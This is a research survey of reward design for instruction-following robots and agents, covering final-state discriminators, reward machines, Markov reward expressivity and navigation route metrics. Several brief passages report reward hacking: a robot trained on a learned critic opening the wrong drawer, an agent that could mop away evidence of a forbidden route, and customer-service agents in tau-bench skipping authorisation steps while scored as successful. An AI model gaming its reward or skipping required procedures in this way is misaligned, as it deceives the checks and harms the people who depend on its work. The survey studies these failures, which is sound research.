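*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared a whole-trajectory reward with GAIL and AIRL. A model pretrained on videos of people doing everyday tasks converts the task description and a video of the complete attempt into vectors. The agent's only reward is the similarity between these vectors, given at the end of the attempt. On three simulated tasks (closing a drawer, closing a door and pressing a button), agents trained this way earned more than twice as much true reward as those trained with GAIL or AIRL.

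GAIL and AIRL, the step-level discriminators, received the simulator's exact state instead of video, but each had only one demonstration to learn from. The result shows that knowledge from pretraining can outweigh the disadvantage of a single score per attempt. It doesn't show that whole-trajectory rewards are better in general, because the step-level discriminators had so little data.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) more directly tested the binary reward that Zhou and Small suspected in AGILE. The researchers trained the same vision-language model to score complete videos of simulated robot tasks either as success or failure, or by how much progress the robot had made. In both cases, the robot received the score only at the end. The learned progress scores worked almost as well as the true success signal, but the learned success-or-failure score did significantly worse.

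The trouble came from learning the yes-or-no reward, not from its being binary, since the true signal in these tasks was binary too. A plausible reason is that a mistake in a binary score turns a failure into a full success, while a mistake in a progress score may change it by only one level. However, the policies had already trained on demonstrations, so successes were probably less rare than for AGILE's agents.

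Rewards given during the attempt have shown a smaller advantage. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, trained three rewards from one vision-language model and used each to improve the same robot policy. One judged whether the task was complete, another estimated progress, and the third compared the current image with an earlier one. The figures are success rates in percent on simulated tasks, with the standard deviation over five evaluations:

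| Reward | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6 ± 3.3 |
| Completion | 57.0 ± 2.2 |
| Comparison of two images | 56.6 ± 1.2 |
| Progress | 58.9 ± 2.2 |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7 ± 1.9 |

The progress reward did best among the learned rewards, but the differences are about as large as the variation between evaluations, and each row describes a single trained policy. The progress model also had an advantage in training, because the researchers fine-tuned its image encoder but kept the other two models' encoders fixed. Even the simulator's own reward improved the policy by only 5 points, so there was little room for the rewards to differ in this test.

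*WoVR*, which trains robot policies inside a learned simulator, includes a better-controlled comparison of two reward models, in which nothing else changes. One is a small classifier that judges success from a single image, and the other is a vision-language model that estimates progress from four successive images and the task text. The policy trained with the progress reward improved faster at first, but both policies ended up about equally good. Generating practice attempts took about three times as long with the vision-language model, so *WoVR* uses the small classifier in its main experiments.

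Adding earlier images can make the reward more accurate. In *DenseReward* (2026), a model that estimates a robot's progress had an average error of 0.096 with the current image alone, 0.088 with one earlier image and 0.081 with two. These figures measure how well the model predicts the reward, not how well a policy learns from it.

More frequent rewards do not help when they also go to behavior that doesn't follow the instruction. In *CriticHack*, training a robot on Robometer's final score made it open the wrong drawer more often. Luo and colleagues also tried the training recipe recommended for Robometer, which rewards estimated progress at every step and ends the attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.1 percentage points, almost exactly as much as with the final score, while success rose by only 5.7 points, compared with 10.2 with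 the final score. In a related set of attempts, the recipe's success test accepted 89% of the wrong-drawer failures but only 73% of the real successes.

Changing the images that Robometer received did help. Luo and colleagues re-rendered each attempt with every object not named in the instruction returned to its original position, so that opening the wrong drawer no longer looked like progress. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by only 1.9 points, which is within the margin of error.

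## Which instructions can be judged from the final state alone?

"Go to X" and "move X to Y" describe where things should end up, so the final state is enough to judge them. Other instructions also concern what happens on the way. A final-state discriminator cannot enforce an instruction if two trajectories can end in the same state and only one of them obeys it.

Suppose trajectory τ obeys instruction c, trajectory τ′ disobeys it, and both end in state s. A final-state discriminator D receives the same input (c, s) for both, so it must give both the same score, D(c, s).

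Here is the test applied to the four cup instructions:

- (a) "put the cup on the kitchen table" passes. At the end the cup is on the table or it isn't, and the route makes no difference.
- (b) "without entering the bedroom" fails, because the direct route and the detour can end in the same state.
- (c) "after closing the window" fails. One robot closes the window and then puts down the cup. Another puts down the cup, closes the window and returns to the table.
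- (d) "slowly" fails, because a robot can carry the cup to the same spot at any speed.

A final-state discriminator can still enforce part of (c) by rejecting attempts that leave the window open. This catches a robot that never closes the window, but not one that closes it last.

An agent may also obey an instruction that can't be judged from the final state alone, but for a reason unrelated to the instruction. Suppose the agent is told to reach a goal without entering the bedroom, and the route through the bedroom is a detour. With a discounted reward, the agent earns more by taking the direct route because it is shorter, so it stays out of the bedroom. If the route through the bedroom were shorter, the agent would take it to earn the same higher reward.

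If an instruction passes the test, a correct discriminator exists, but the training examples may not be enough to identify it. *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning* (Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a demonstration that ends with a triangle between a circle and a square. The goal might be to put the shapes in that exact order, to put the triangle close to both other shapes, or only to put it close to the square. The method chooses between these possible goals by generating new arrangements and asking a person which are acceptable.

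### What evidence each kind of instruction needs

Instructions that fail the test differ in how much more a discriminator needs:

| Kind | Example | Least evidence that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| End arrangement | "build a line of red blocks" | the last state |
| Change | "move the stapler left" | the first and last states |
| Prohibition | "without entering the bedroom" | every state, taken one at a time |
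| Waypoint | "go to the kitchen by way of the hall" | every state, and a record of whether the robot has been in the hall |
| Order | "close the window, then put down the cup" | a record of which events have already happened |
| Count | "knock twice" | a running count of separate events |
| Manner | "slowly", "carefully" | the speed or force at each step |
| Economy | "by the shortest way" | the length of the route, and of the routes the robot could have taken |

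A prohibition requires less information about the trajectory than a waypoint does, because a single bad state violates the prohibition and a penalty at that step is enough. For a waypoint, rewarding every step in the hall would encourage the robot to linger there, so the reward has to track whether the robot has already visited the hall.

An instruction to go "by the shortest way" is the hardest kind to judge, because it requires comparing the robot's route with routes it did not take. But it is easy to reward, because discounting already favours shorter routes. Discounting does this for every instruction, though, so it works against the robot learning to follow "take the long way round".

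Manner varies. A speed limit applies to each step separately, while "carefully" may depend on contact forces that few discriminators receive.

The success checks for 84 simulated robot tasks in *RobotWorld* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) use a similar range of evidence. Some checks need only the final arrangement, such as whether a drawer is closed. For reverse parking, the check also covers how the car entered the space and whether it crossed a boundary, and a perfect final position does not make up for a violation. A hovering drone must keep its load steady for at least the last two seconds. A robot that plays the same piano note twice must release the key in between, because otherwise one long press could count as two.

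Some instructions that mention a number or an order can still be judged from the final state. "Put exactly three fruits on the plate" is one, because the fruits are still there to count at the end, unlike the knocks in "knock twice." Yang and colleagues make the same distinction for stacks of blocks, where a required order from bottom to top does not by itself determine the order in which the robot picks up the blocks.

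Sometimes the wording leaves the kind of instruction open. Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues (2019), in *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions*, discuss the requirement that a robot visit the kitchen and the office. It may or may not imply an order, and even "kitchen first" has two readings. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences, the looser reading is

F(kitchen ∧ F office)

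where F means "now or at some later time". The route office, kitchen, office satisfies this formula, because the robot does visit the office after the kitchen. To rule that route out, the designer must add a second condition:

(¬office) U kitchen

Under the stricter reading, the robot stays out of the office until it has been in the kitchen, so the instruction combines a sequence with a prohibition.

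Menghi and colleagues collected 245 mission requirements from robotics papers and reduced them to 22 such patterns, covering visits, patrols, avoidance, counts and reactions to events. Two of the researchers then independently matched the patterns to 436 requirements, nearly all from robot applications that practitioners had built. The patterns could express 370 of these requirements. At least one researcher found the requirement ambiguous in 102 cases, and in another 156 neither did, but they chose different patterns. They agreed on only 112, although they were using their own catalogue. When an instruction is ambiguous in this way, a discriminator trained on examples will learn whichever interpretation the examples happen to show.

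### Comparing the last state with the first

"Move the stapler left" cannot be judged from the final state alone. Suppose the stapler ends up in the middle of the desk. The robot obeyed if the stapler started on the right and disobeyed if it started on the left. A classifier that also receives the first state can tell these cases apart.

Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) built such a classifier in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*. Their method, LOReL (Language-conditioned Offline Reward Learning), learns a reward R(s₀, s, c) that estimates whether the change from the first image s₀ to the current image s fulfils the instruction c.

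The training data came from 3,000 recordings of a robot arm at a desk, left over from another learning experiment. In many of them, the robot completed no task. Crowd workers watched each recording and wrote a command that described what the robot did, such as "open the left drawer". After Nair and colleagues removed the recordings in which workers saw no task or couldn't tell what was happening, about 1,600 remained.

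The classifier learned from three kinds of example:

- The positives pair an image from the first quarter of a recording with one from the last quarter, together with the command written for that recording.
- Some negatives pair the images with a command from a different recording. Żołna and colleagues used the same kind of mismatch in their grid world.
- Other negatives keep the right command but swap the two images. A drawer that opens in the recording now appears to close, so the classifier can't score well just by recognising a drawer.

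LOReL does not need good demonstrations, because it never copies the robot's actions. To act, the system samples short sequences of actions, predicts the resulting images with a learned video model, and refines the sequences that the classifier scores highest.

In simulation, LOReL completed 56% of attempts at six tasks, such as turning a tap left. It beat the next-best method, imitation of the recorded actions, by more than 25%. When volunteers reworded the commands in their own way, success fell only to 46%, largely thanks to a pretrained language model that encoded the text. On the physical robot, Nair and colleagues ran ten trials per task, with and without the swapped images in training. The figures are success rates in percent:

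| Task | With swapped images | Without |
|---|---|---|
| "Open the left drawer" | 90 | 30 |
| "Open the right drawer" | 40 | 0 |
| "Move the stapler" | 50 | 0 |
| "Reach the marker" | 70 | 70 |
| "Reach the cabinet" | 80 | 80 |
| Average | 66 | 36 |

The swapped images helped with the three tasks that change an object but made no difference to the two "reach" tasks, which can be judged from the last image alone. This fits the classification above, but ten trials per task is a small sample. In simulation, with 50,000 recordings of a single scene, leaving out the swapped images lowered performance by only one point.

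A first-and-last classifier can't enforce an instruction if two trajectories share both their first and last states and only one obeys. It still can't enforce cup instructions (b), (c) and (d), because the attempts compared earlier can all start from the same state as well. With the extra image, though, it can judge a command such as "leave everything else where it was".

Nair and colleagues acknowledge that LOReL cannot capture tasks such as "move in a circle slowly". They suggest training on full video clips instead.

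Their own data contains such commands. Of the 1,128 descriptions covered by the 25 most frequent commands, 53 (about 5%) are "open and close the drawer" or "open and close the left drawer". If the drawer starts closed, the first and last images look as if the robot had never touched it. Training on these examples could teach the classifier that doing nothing fulfils the command. Another 24 descriptions are "move the stapler around on the table", which the classifier can recognise only if the stapler ends up somewhere new.

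### When the past leaves a trace

Whether an instruction passes the test depends on what the state contains. If the robot's wheels leave wet tracks on the bedroom floor, the detour and the direct route end in different states, so a final-state discriminator can enforce (b). A broken plate is also evidence of a fall. If the state includes a clock, the discriminator can require a minimum duration for (d), although a robot could meet it by waiting in the hall and then rushing.

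An agent in training may also learn to remove the trace. If wet tracks lower its reward, it can mop the floor instead of staying out of the bedroom. A discriminator that relies on traces is safest when the trace is hard to undo, as with the plate.

In practice a discriminator usually receives a camera image, which may hide much of the state. Two different states can then produce the same input, and the proof applies to them as well. Even (a) can fail, because a cup that the gripper holds just over the table may look the same from above as a cup standing on it. Yang and colleagues avoid this mistake in one of their tasks by reading from the simulator whether the mug touches the table and whether the gripper has let go.

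Bahdanau and colleagues designed GridLU so that the agent changes colour while it carries a block. The image therefore shows the complete state of the world.

A real camera may miss the evidence that an accident leaves behind. *FailBench* (2026), a study of how well vision-language models judge robot tasks, describes an attempt in which the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl. The apple was outside the picture in every later frame, but the model wrongly reported that it was clearly visible in the bowl.

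A designer can also add the trace to the state, for example as a flag that switches on when the robot enters the bedroom. With this flag, (b) passes the test. Reward machines keep such records systematically. If the state contains the complete history, every instruction passes because two different trajectories never end in the same state, but the final-state discriminator is then a whole-trajectory discriminator.

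### Are most commands about outcomes anyway?

One could object that this limit rarely matters, because people who ask for a cup on the table mostly care where the cup ends up. In line with this view, robotics papers typically define success as a function of the final image, as *MotIF* (2024) points out.

Counts of robot commands seem to support the objection. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) examined widely used robot instruction datasets in *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*. Fewer than 1% of the commands contained a negation, and conditionals were similarly rare. RT-1, one of the largest datasets, has more than 3.7 million commands, but only 577 are distinct, and they use only 49 different words. Counting negations misses some prohibitions, such as "keep out of the bedroom". More importantly, researchers wrote many of these commands from templates, so the counts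 describe what robots train on and may not reflect what people would ask of them.

Navigation data gives a different picture. Ku, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Room-Across-Room*, analysed instructions for 25 routes from Room-to-Room and 25 from each part of their own larger dataset. The figures are the percentages of instructions with each feature:

| Feature | Room-to-Room | Room-Across-Room |
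|---|---|---|
| Sequence, as in "the next door" | 16 | 24–52 |
| Condition in time, as in "until you come to" | 28 | 32–52 |

The range covers Hindi, Telugu, and Indian and US English, with US English highest. These figures have the opposite bias, because the researchers asked people to describe a route. None of the counts is broken down by the evidence needed to judge the instructions, so the share of everyday commands that specify path, order or manner remains unknown, though it clearly depends on the job.

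Robot models may also follow such commands poorly because the commands are rare in training data. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates instructions about what to do from instructions about how to do it, such as where to grasp an object or which path to take. Current robot models were consistently weak at following instructions about how to do a task, and the study suggests that their training data is one reason. *ExecVLA* (2026) reports that a robot model followed such constraints much more reliably when its training data labelled them explicitly.

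Commands about outcomes also carry unstated limits. Someone who tells a robot to "put the cup on the kitchen table" also expects it not to spill the tea, scrape the wall or swing the cup past a child's head. A final-state discriminator can learn to reject spills if its training examples include them, but it can't detect the near miss with the child, which leaves no trace in the final state.

Software agents can reach a good outcome through a bad procedure. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied three language models that handled customer requests for an airline and a shop in τ-bench, a standard test. The test's usual score gives the same credit to an agent that skips an authorisation step as to one that follows every rule. The researchers had GPT-5, one of the three models, judge the complete transcripts, and it found violations in 27–78% of the attempts that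 the test had counted as successes.

The figure doesn't transfer directly to a robot at home. It includes false statements to customers as well as forbidden actions, and it depends on how a model judged the transcripts. The agents had also received written rules, which the customers' requests did not mention. Still, the figure shows that a check on outcomes can approve many attempts that the people responsible would reject.

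Many unstated limits are the same for every command, such as not moving fast near a person. A designer can enforce these with a fixed penalty at each step and keep a final-state discriminator for the goal. A fixed penalty cannot cover limits that come from the instruction, such as staying out of the bedroom on this trip but not on the next.

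## Can a reward with memory replace a judgement of the whole trajectory?

Agents have often learned poorly from a single score for the whole trajectory, but rewards for single steps do not depend on what happened earlier. One compromise is to keep the step-by-step rewards and add a small record of what has happened so far.

### What separate step rewards cannot add up to

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a Markov reward can express. A task can mean three things in their analysis:

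- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy does worse
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
- an ordering of trajectories, such as "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least get halfway in under twenty"

For each meaning, they prove that some task in some environment has no Markov reward that captures it.

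One of their examples is "always move in the same direction". An agent on a grid sees only its coordinates, and four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. Suppose the agent may start in any cell. If "always up" is optimal, then moving up must be an optimal move in every cell, and the same holds for the other three directions. Every move in every cell is then optimal, so an agent that zigzags earns as much as one that goes straight. Giving the four policies different values doesn't help. If "always up" earns less than the best possible value, then some other move is better in at least one cell, and a policy that goes up everywhere except in that cell beats it. (If the agent always starts from the same cell, a reward can keep it going straight, because its position shows which way it has been moving.)

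Another example has two states with two actions each, and the acceptable policies choose a different action in each state. For instance, a robot passes two doorbells and has to ring exactly one. The reward at the first bell is x₁ for ringing it and x₀ for not ringing it, and the rewards at the second are y₁ and y₀. Discounting would only rescale the y values, so we can leave it out.

Obedient attempts: x₁ + y₀ and x₀ + y₁

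Disobedient attempts: x₁ + y₁ and x₀ + y₀

The two obedient returns have the same sum as the two disobedient ones. If both obedient attempts earn the maximum, say 10, the disobedient returns must also add up to 20. Neither can exceed 10, so both equal 10, and a robot that rings both bells earns as much as one that rings one. A whole-trajectory score can avoid this by giving 1 to the obedient attempts and 0 to the others.

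Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in environments with a few states. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside contrived cases, although random sets of policies are weak evidence about the commands people give.

A designer can check whether rewards can express a given task. The value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights record how often the policy takes each action in each state. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality, and a linear program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. This check takes polynomial time, but it needs a complete description of the environment and rewards that can take any value. With yes-or-no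 rewards like AGILE's, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments, but no single reward that works in all of them. Trying to learn one instruction-following reward for every house can therefore fail, even when a suitable reward exists for each house.

### Several objectives, risk, and keeping options open

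Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give sharper conditions for three families of tasks. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment seldom finds the best one. (A Markov reward always exists if the only aim is to make one chosen policy optimal, provided that policy takes a fixed action in each state.)

| Family | Example | When a Markov reward can express it |
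|---|---|---|
| Several objectives | "be quick, but above all don't spill" | only if the objectives combine as a weighted sum |
| Risk-sensitive | "take no chances with the good china" | only if the attitude to risk amounts to rescaling the return |
| Modal | "always be able to get back to the charger" | in any one known environment, but not in all environments at once |

"Above all" means a strict priority, and no weighted sum provides one except in trivial cases. However large the weight on spilling, a big enough gain in speed can outweigh a small enough risk of a spill.

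A risk-averse agent may prefer a policy that always earns 5 to one that earns 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, even though the gamble has a higher average, 5.5. For example, an agent that maximised the average square root of its return would choose the safe policy, with 2.24 against 1.66. But Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of another reward's return on every conceivable trajectory, at least if the discount factor is 0.5 or more. Whether a gamble is worth taking for such an agent depends on how much it has already earned, and a Markov reward does not depend on that.

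Memory helps with risk, since a running total of past reward would let a designer reward the agent with the square root of that total at the end. It doesn't settle the modal case, where the robot must remain able to return to the charger but need not do so, because a record of the robot's actions doesn't show what else it could have done.

Even a score for the whole trajectory can't express some requirements. "Ring the bell on at least half of your rounds", for example, is about how often something happens across many attempts. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective and proves that no average of scores for single trajectories can express a threshold of this kind. If ringing raises the score, the agent gets the highest average by ringing on every round, even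 though half would meet the requirement.

### A machine for the window and the cup

Remembering which events have occurred takes much less memory than keeping a running total. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a *reward machine* as a finite automaton that tracks the agent and outputs the reward. It has a few states of its own, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each transition. A *labelling function* supplies the events that occurred at each step. The paper's running example is a robot that has to deliver coffee without stepping on the decorations.

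The same pattern applies to the instruction "close the window, then put the cup on the table, never entering the bedroom". Suppose the window is open at the start. The labelling function outputs three events: *closes* (the window goes from open to closed), *places* (the robot sets the cup on the table) and *bedroom* (the robot is in the bedroom).

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
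| u₀: window still to close | bedroom | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | closes, not bedroom | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | anything else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁: cup still to place | bedroom | failed | 0 |
| u₁ | places, not bedroom | done | 1 |
| u₁ | anything else | u₁ | 0 |

The attempt ends when the machine reaches "done" or "failed". A robot that closes the window and then places the cup moves the machine from u₀ through u₁ to "done" and receives a reward of 1. A robot that places the cup, closes the window and returns to the table leaves the machine in u₁ and receives no reward. The machine ends in different states even though the flat looks the same after both attempts.

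The choice of events matters. If *places* meant "the cup is on the table" instead of "the robot sets it down", the disobedient robot would earn its reward one step after closing the window, because the cup would already be on the table.

The reward is not Markov over the state s of the flat, since the same step of setting down the cup earns 0 or 1 depending on the past. It becomes Markov over the pair (s, u). Write L(s, a, s′) for the events that the labelling function reports, δ_u for the machine's transition rule and δ_r for its rewards. Then

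u′ = δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′))

r = δ_r(u, L(s, a, s′))

Neither formula uses anything from before the current step. The probability of reaching s′ still depends only on s and a, so the pairs form an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which every policy has the same expected return as under the original task. The policy must also receive u, so it takes the form π(a | s, u). Without u, it could not determine whether the robot should head for the window or the table.

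Here the machine fully replaces a judgement of the whole trajectory. It only doubles the number of situations the robot must learn to handle, with one set for u₀ and one for u₁. By comparison, a robot with four possible actions can produce 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, different action sequences in 30 steps.

The agent can also use the machine's rules to learn faster. If the robot places the cup too early, Toro Icarte and colleagues also add an imagined experience to the robot's training data, in which the machine was in u₁ and the same step earned a reward of 1. The robot can thus learn how to finish the task even if it has never closed the window before placing the cup.

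### Temporal logic as a source of machines

A designer can also write the instruction as a formula in temporal logic. With F again for "now or at some later time" and G for "at every step", it reads

G(¬bedroom) ∧ F(closes ∧ F places)

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) contrasts the formula, which specifies what should happen, with the machine, which is a procedure for rewarding the agent. Software can convert many formulas into machines. *Skill Machines* (2022) describes the usual result, a machine that gives a reward of 1 for a transition that completes the task and 0 for every other transition.

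Each notation can express things the other can't. Subramani and colleagues point out that a formula can only be true or false of a trajectory. In the table above, a robot that enters the bedroom earns 0, the same as one that never finishes. A designer who considers entering the bedroom worse than not finishing can change the reward for entering "failed" to −1. The reward then distinguishes three outcomes, while a single formula can distinguish only two.

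Temporal logic can state goals with no deadline. A robot that sets off for the kitchen with a chance of one in a million at each step will certainly get there eventually, so it satisfies "go to the kitchen at some point". But if setting off earns a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the robot's expected discounted reward is only about 0.0001, hardly more than the 0 for a robot that never goes. This difference between the notations matters little for attempts with a time limit.

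Reward machines also can't count without limit. They can track "knock twice" with one state for each number of knocks so far, but "knock once for every step you climbed" needs a separate state for every possible number of steps.

### Learning what to remember

Someone has to write a reward machine and supply a detector for each event. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learned the memory from data instead. Their training set consists of trajectories, each with a single number as its label, the total reward it deserves. A recurrent network (an LSTM, which carries a short list of numbers h from one step to the next) reads the trajectory and outputs a reward at every step:

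h_{t+1} = δ(h_t, s_t, a_t)

r_t = R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1})

Training adjusts δ and R until the rewards add up to the label. The equations have the same form as a reward machine's, with h in place of u, and the agent likewise receives h as part of its state.

In the Key task, an agent that sees only its position must visit one zone before another zone gives reward. A model without memory predicted total reward with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best design overall. In Charger, the reward depends on how long the agent has charged, and in Timer, the treasure gives negative reward until step 50 and positive reward afterwards. Agents trained with the best design performed nearly as well as agents given the true reward and hidden information, and outperformed them on Timer and a lunar landing task.

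One of the designs resembles a whole-trajectory discriminator. It was trained to predict only the total, and the researchers then calculated each step's reward from how much that step changed the prediction. It predicted the totals well, with an error of 0.36 on Key, but its step rewards were often poor. In the landing task, the craft had to take off again and hover after 50 steps on the pad. Agents trained on this design's rewards almost never learned to hover, while those trained on the best design's rewards did so reliably. An accurate judgement of the whole attempt doesn't guarantee useful rewards for its steps.

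The evidence comes from easy conditions. A program supplied the labels, the tasks had no camera images or language, and the researchers limited h to two numbers because they knew that two would suffice. However, the method tolerated labelling errors. In most tests, the researchers had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best design did as badly as the memoryless model did with clean labels. Early and colleagues considered transformers, which relate all the steps of a sequence to one another, but thought them a less natural fit because they carry no memory forward.

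| | Reward machine | Learned memory |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | a detector for each event, and explicit rules | many attempts with trustworthy scores |
| How it typically fails | one wrong detection puts it in the wrong state | the training attempts never showed the difference that matters |
| A new instruction | a new machine, often with the same detectors | new labels, unless the model takes the instruction as input |
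| How to check it | read the rules | run test attempts and look at the rewards |

### Why manner resists a small automaton

A fixed speed limit can enforce "slowly" without any memory, but "carefully" is harder. The right speed depends on how full the cup is and how close the wall is, and a jerk matters more once the tea has begun to slosh. An automaton can track these quantities only by dividing them into levels, and ten levels each for speed, fullness and sloshing make 1,000 combinations. Charger has the same problem on a smaller scale, because an automaton needs a separate state for each level of charge, while the recurrent network can store the level as a number.

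The designer could instead define a single event, "the robot is being careless". The automaton would then be tiny, but the detector for that event would have to solve the original problem. A more promising approach uses the general form of the reward machine, which assigns each state a reward function instead of a fixed number. The machine could track the window and the cup while a learned step-level reward scores how the robot carries the cup. That reward could still miss faults that show only over several steps, such as hesitation, unless it also had a memory.

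### Language models that write the machine

Hand-written machines, like hand-written rewards, require an expert for each new instruction. Language models can now do much of this work. In *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o wrote the machine from a description and a picture of the task, along with the code for its detectors and a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". On three long grid-world tasks with keys and locked doors, the agent with the generated machine earned close to the full reward, while the other methods made no progress. The policy received the instruction for the current machine state as input, so it could also complete an unseen task made up of familiar steps.

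These results are more about how fast the agent learns than whether it follows instructions. The door was locked, so the agent had to fetch the key before opening it, and a final-state check would have enforced the same order. The machine helped the agent learn faster by rewarding progress along the way.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) tested tasks in which the order is part of the command. A language model wrote the events and the machine for twelve commands, ten times each. The machine was equivalent to an expert's in 114 of the 120 runs and malformed in the other six. When the model received the expert's list of events, it succeeded in all 120 runs.

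A vision-language model then served as the labelling function, reporting which events held in each camera image. The researchers compared this reward with two others, for which the same model considered the full command and judged either whether the agent had completed it or how far it had got. The figures are success rates in percent, averaged over five runs:

| Command, shortened | Judging completion | Judging progress | Reward machine |
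|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, then a green, then a blue triangle | 14 | 31 | 100 |
| Visit a red, a blue, then a green object, avoiding triangles | 15 | 9 | 95 |
| Pick up a ball, then a box, then another ball | 44 | 38 | 93 |
| Pick up the red, blue, then green ball, but never a box | 18 | 18 | 56 |
| Place the cube in the drawer | 2 | 6 | 87 |
| Close the drawer and window, then lock both | 9 | 10 | 53 |

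The agents in this table trained with the experts' reward machines, not the generated ones, so no single figure measures the whole process from sentence to behaviour. Memory also doesn't explain the entire gap, because the reward machine did far better even on "Place the cube in the drawer", which can be judged from the final state. With the reward machine, the vision-language model answered simpler questions and the agent earned rewards for intermediate steps. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these advantages from the effect of memory.

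A smaller test does isolate the effect of memory. Parac and colleagues had the model estimate progress on "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" from shuffled images, and measured how well its estimates matched the true order, where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.54 to 0.88 when visited objects turned yellow, so that the state recorded part of the past, and to 0.99 when the system split the attempt at the point where it reached the triangle and judged each part separately.

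Detection errors limited success on closing and locking the drawer and window to 53%; with perfect labels, it would have been 97%. This was the only task that required the model to recognise a closed drawer and window. Because a machine never revisits a transition, one false report of *closes* could let the robot skip the window and still collect its reward. If a detector makes this error at 2% of steps, independently each time, the chance of at least one false report in 30 steps is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

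Parac and colleagues' system therefore keeps a probability for each machine state, based on how often each detector errs. This raised success on the closing and locking task from 16% to the 53% in the table. Estimating the error rates requires some correctly labelled trajectories, so the method still needs a little human work for each new set of events.

The twelve commands also state their order plainly, with words such as "then", "before" and "never". In Menghi and colleagues' study, researchers often disagreed about what a mission requirement meant, and matching one expert's machine 95% of the time doesn't resolve such ambiguity. But a person can read a machine with four states and notice a wrong interpretation before training begins. Creus Castanyer and colleagues include this check as an optional step.

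## What changes when navigation agents are rewarded for the route?

In navigation, researchers can directly test what a route reward adds by training the same agent on the same instructions twice, once with a reward for reaching the destination and once with a reward for following the described route. Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019) ran this experiment in *Stay on the Path*. Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019) repeated it with a different way of scoring routes in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*. Both route rewards compare the agent's path with a recorded one, so nobody has to list events or build detectors.

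### Routes that bend

The test needs instructions whose described route differs from the shortest one. Zhou and Small tested LangGoalIRL on Room-to-Room, which is unsuitable because all its routes are shortest paths.

Jain and colleagues therefore built Room-for-Room (R4R) from the Room-to-Room data. They found pairs of routes where the second starts close to the end of the first, connected them by the shortest path, and joined their instructions. Most Room-to-Room routes have three instructions, so one pair can produce nine joined instructions. In the buildings held back for testing, the average R4R route is 20.2 metres long, but the shortest path between its ends is only 10.1 metres. Some routes return to where they began, so an agent that never moved would count as successful.

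### Two scores for a route

The usual measure of efficiency in navigation is *success weighted by path length* (SPL). A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores the shortest possible distance divided by the distance the agent walked. An agent that obeys an instruction to take a longer route therefore loses points.

Jain and colleagues proposed *coverage weighted by length score* (CLS), which is the product of two numbers:

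- **Coverage** measures how close the agent came to each point of the recorded route. If the nearest point on the agent's path is d metres away, the route point contributes exp(−d / d_th), and coverage is the average of these contributions. The threshold d_th is the distance from the goal within which a stop counts as success, here 3 metres.
- **The length score** compares the agent's path length L with an expected length E, which is the coverage times the length of the recorded route. It equals E / (E + |E − L|), so both shortcuts and wandering lower it.

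Ilharco and colleagues proposed *normalised dynamic time warping* (nDTW), which also takes order into account. It pairs the points of the recorded route R with the points of the agent's path Q, from the first pair to the last, without ever going backwards along either. A point may belong to several pairs. DTW(R, Q) is the total distance between paired points in the cheapest such pairing, and

nDTW(R, Q) = exp( −DTW(R, Q) / (|R| · d_th) )

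where |R| is the number of points in the recorded route. An exact match scores 1. A stricter version, SDTW, gives 0 to any attempt that fails to reach the goal.

Suppose two robots in the hall receive the instruction "go through the kitchen to the bedroom", and each room is a single point 4 metres from each of the other two. The recorded route is hall, kitchen, bedroom. One robot follows it, while the other goes straight from the hall to the bedroom. For the second robot, the pairing with the smallest total distance matches hall with hall and bedroom with bedroom. The kitchen must also be matched with one of the robot's two points, and either adds 4 metres, so the robot's nDTW is exp(−4 / (3 × 3)) = 0.64.

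| Path | Success | SPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, kitchen, bedroom | yes | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hall, bedroom | yes | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.64 |

SPL prefers the robot that ignored the kitchen, and the two route scores prefer the one that obeyed.

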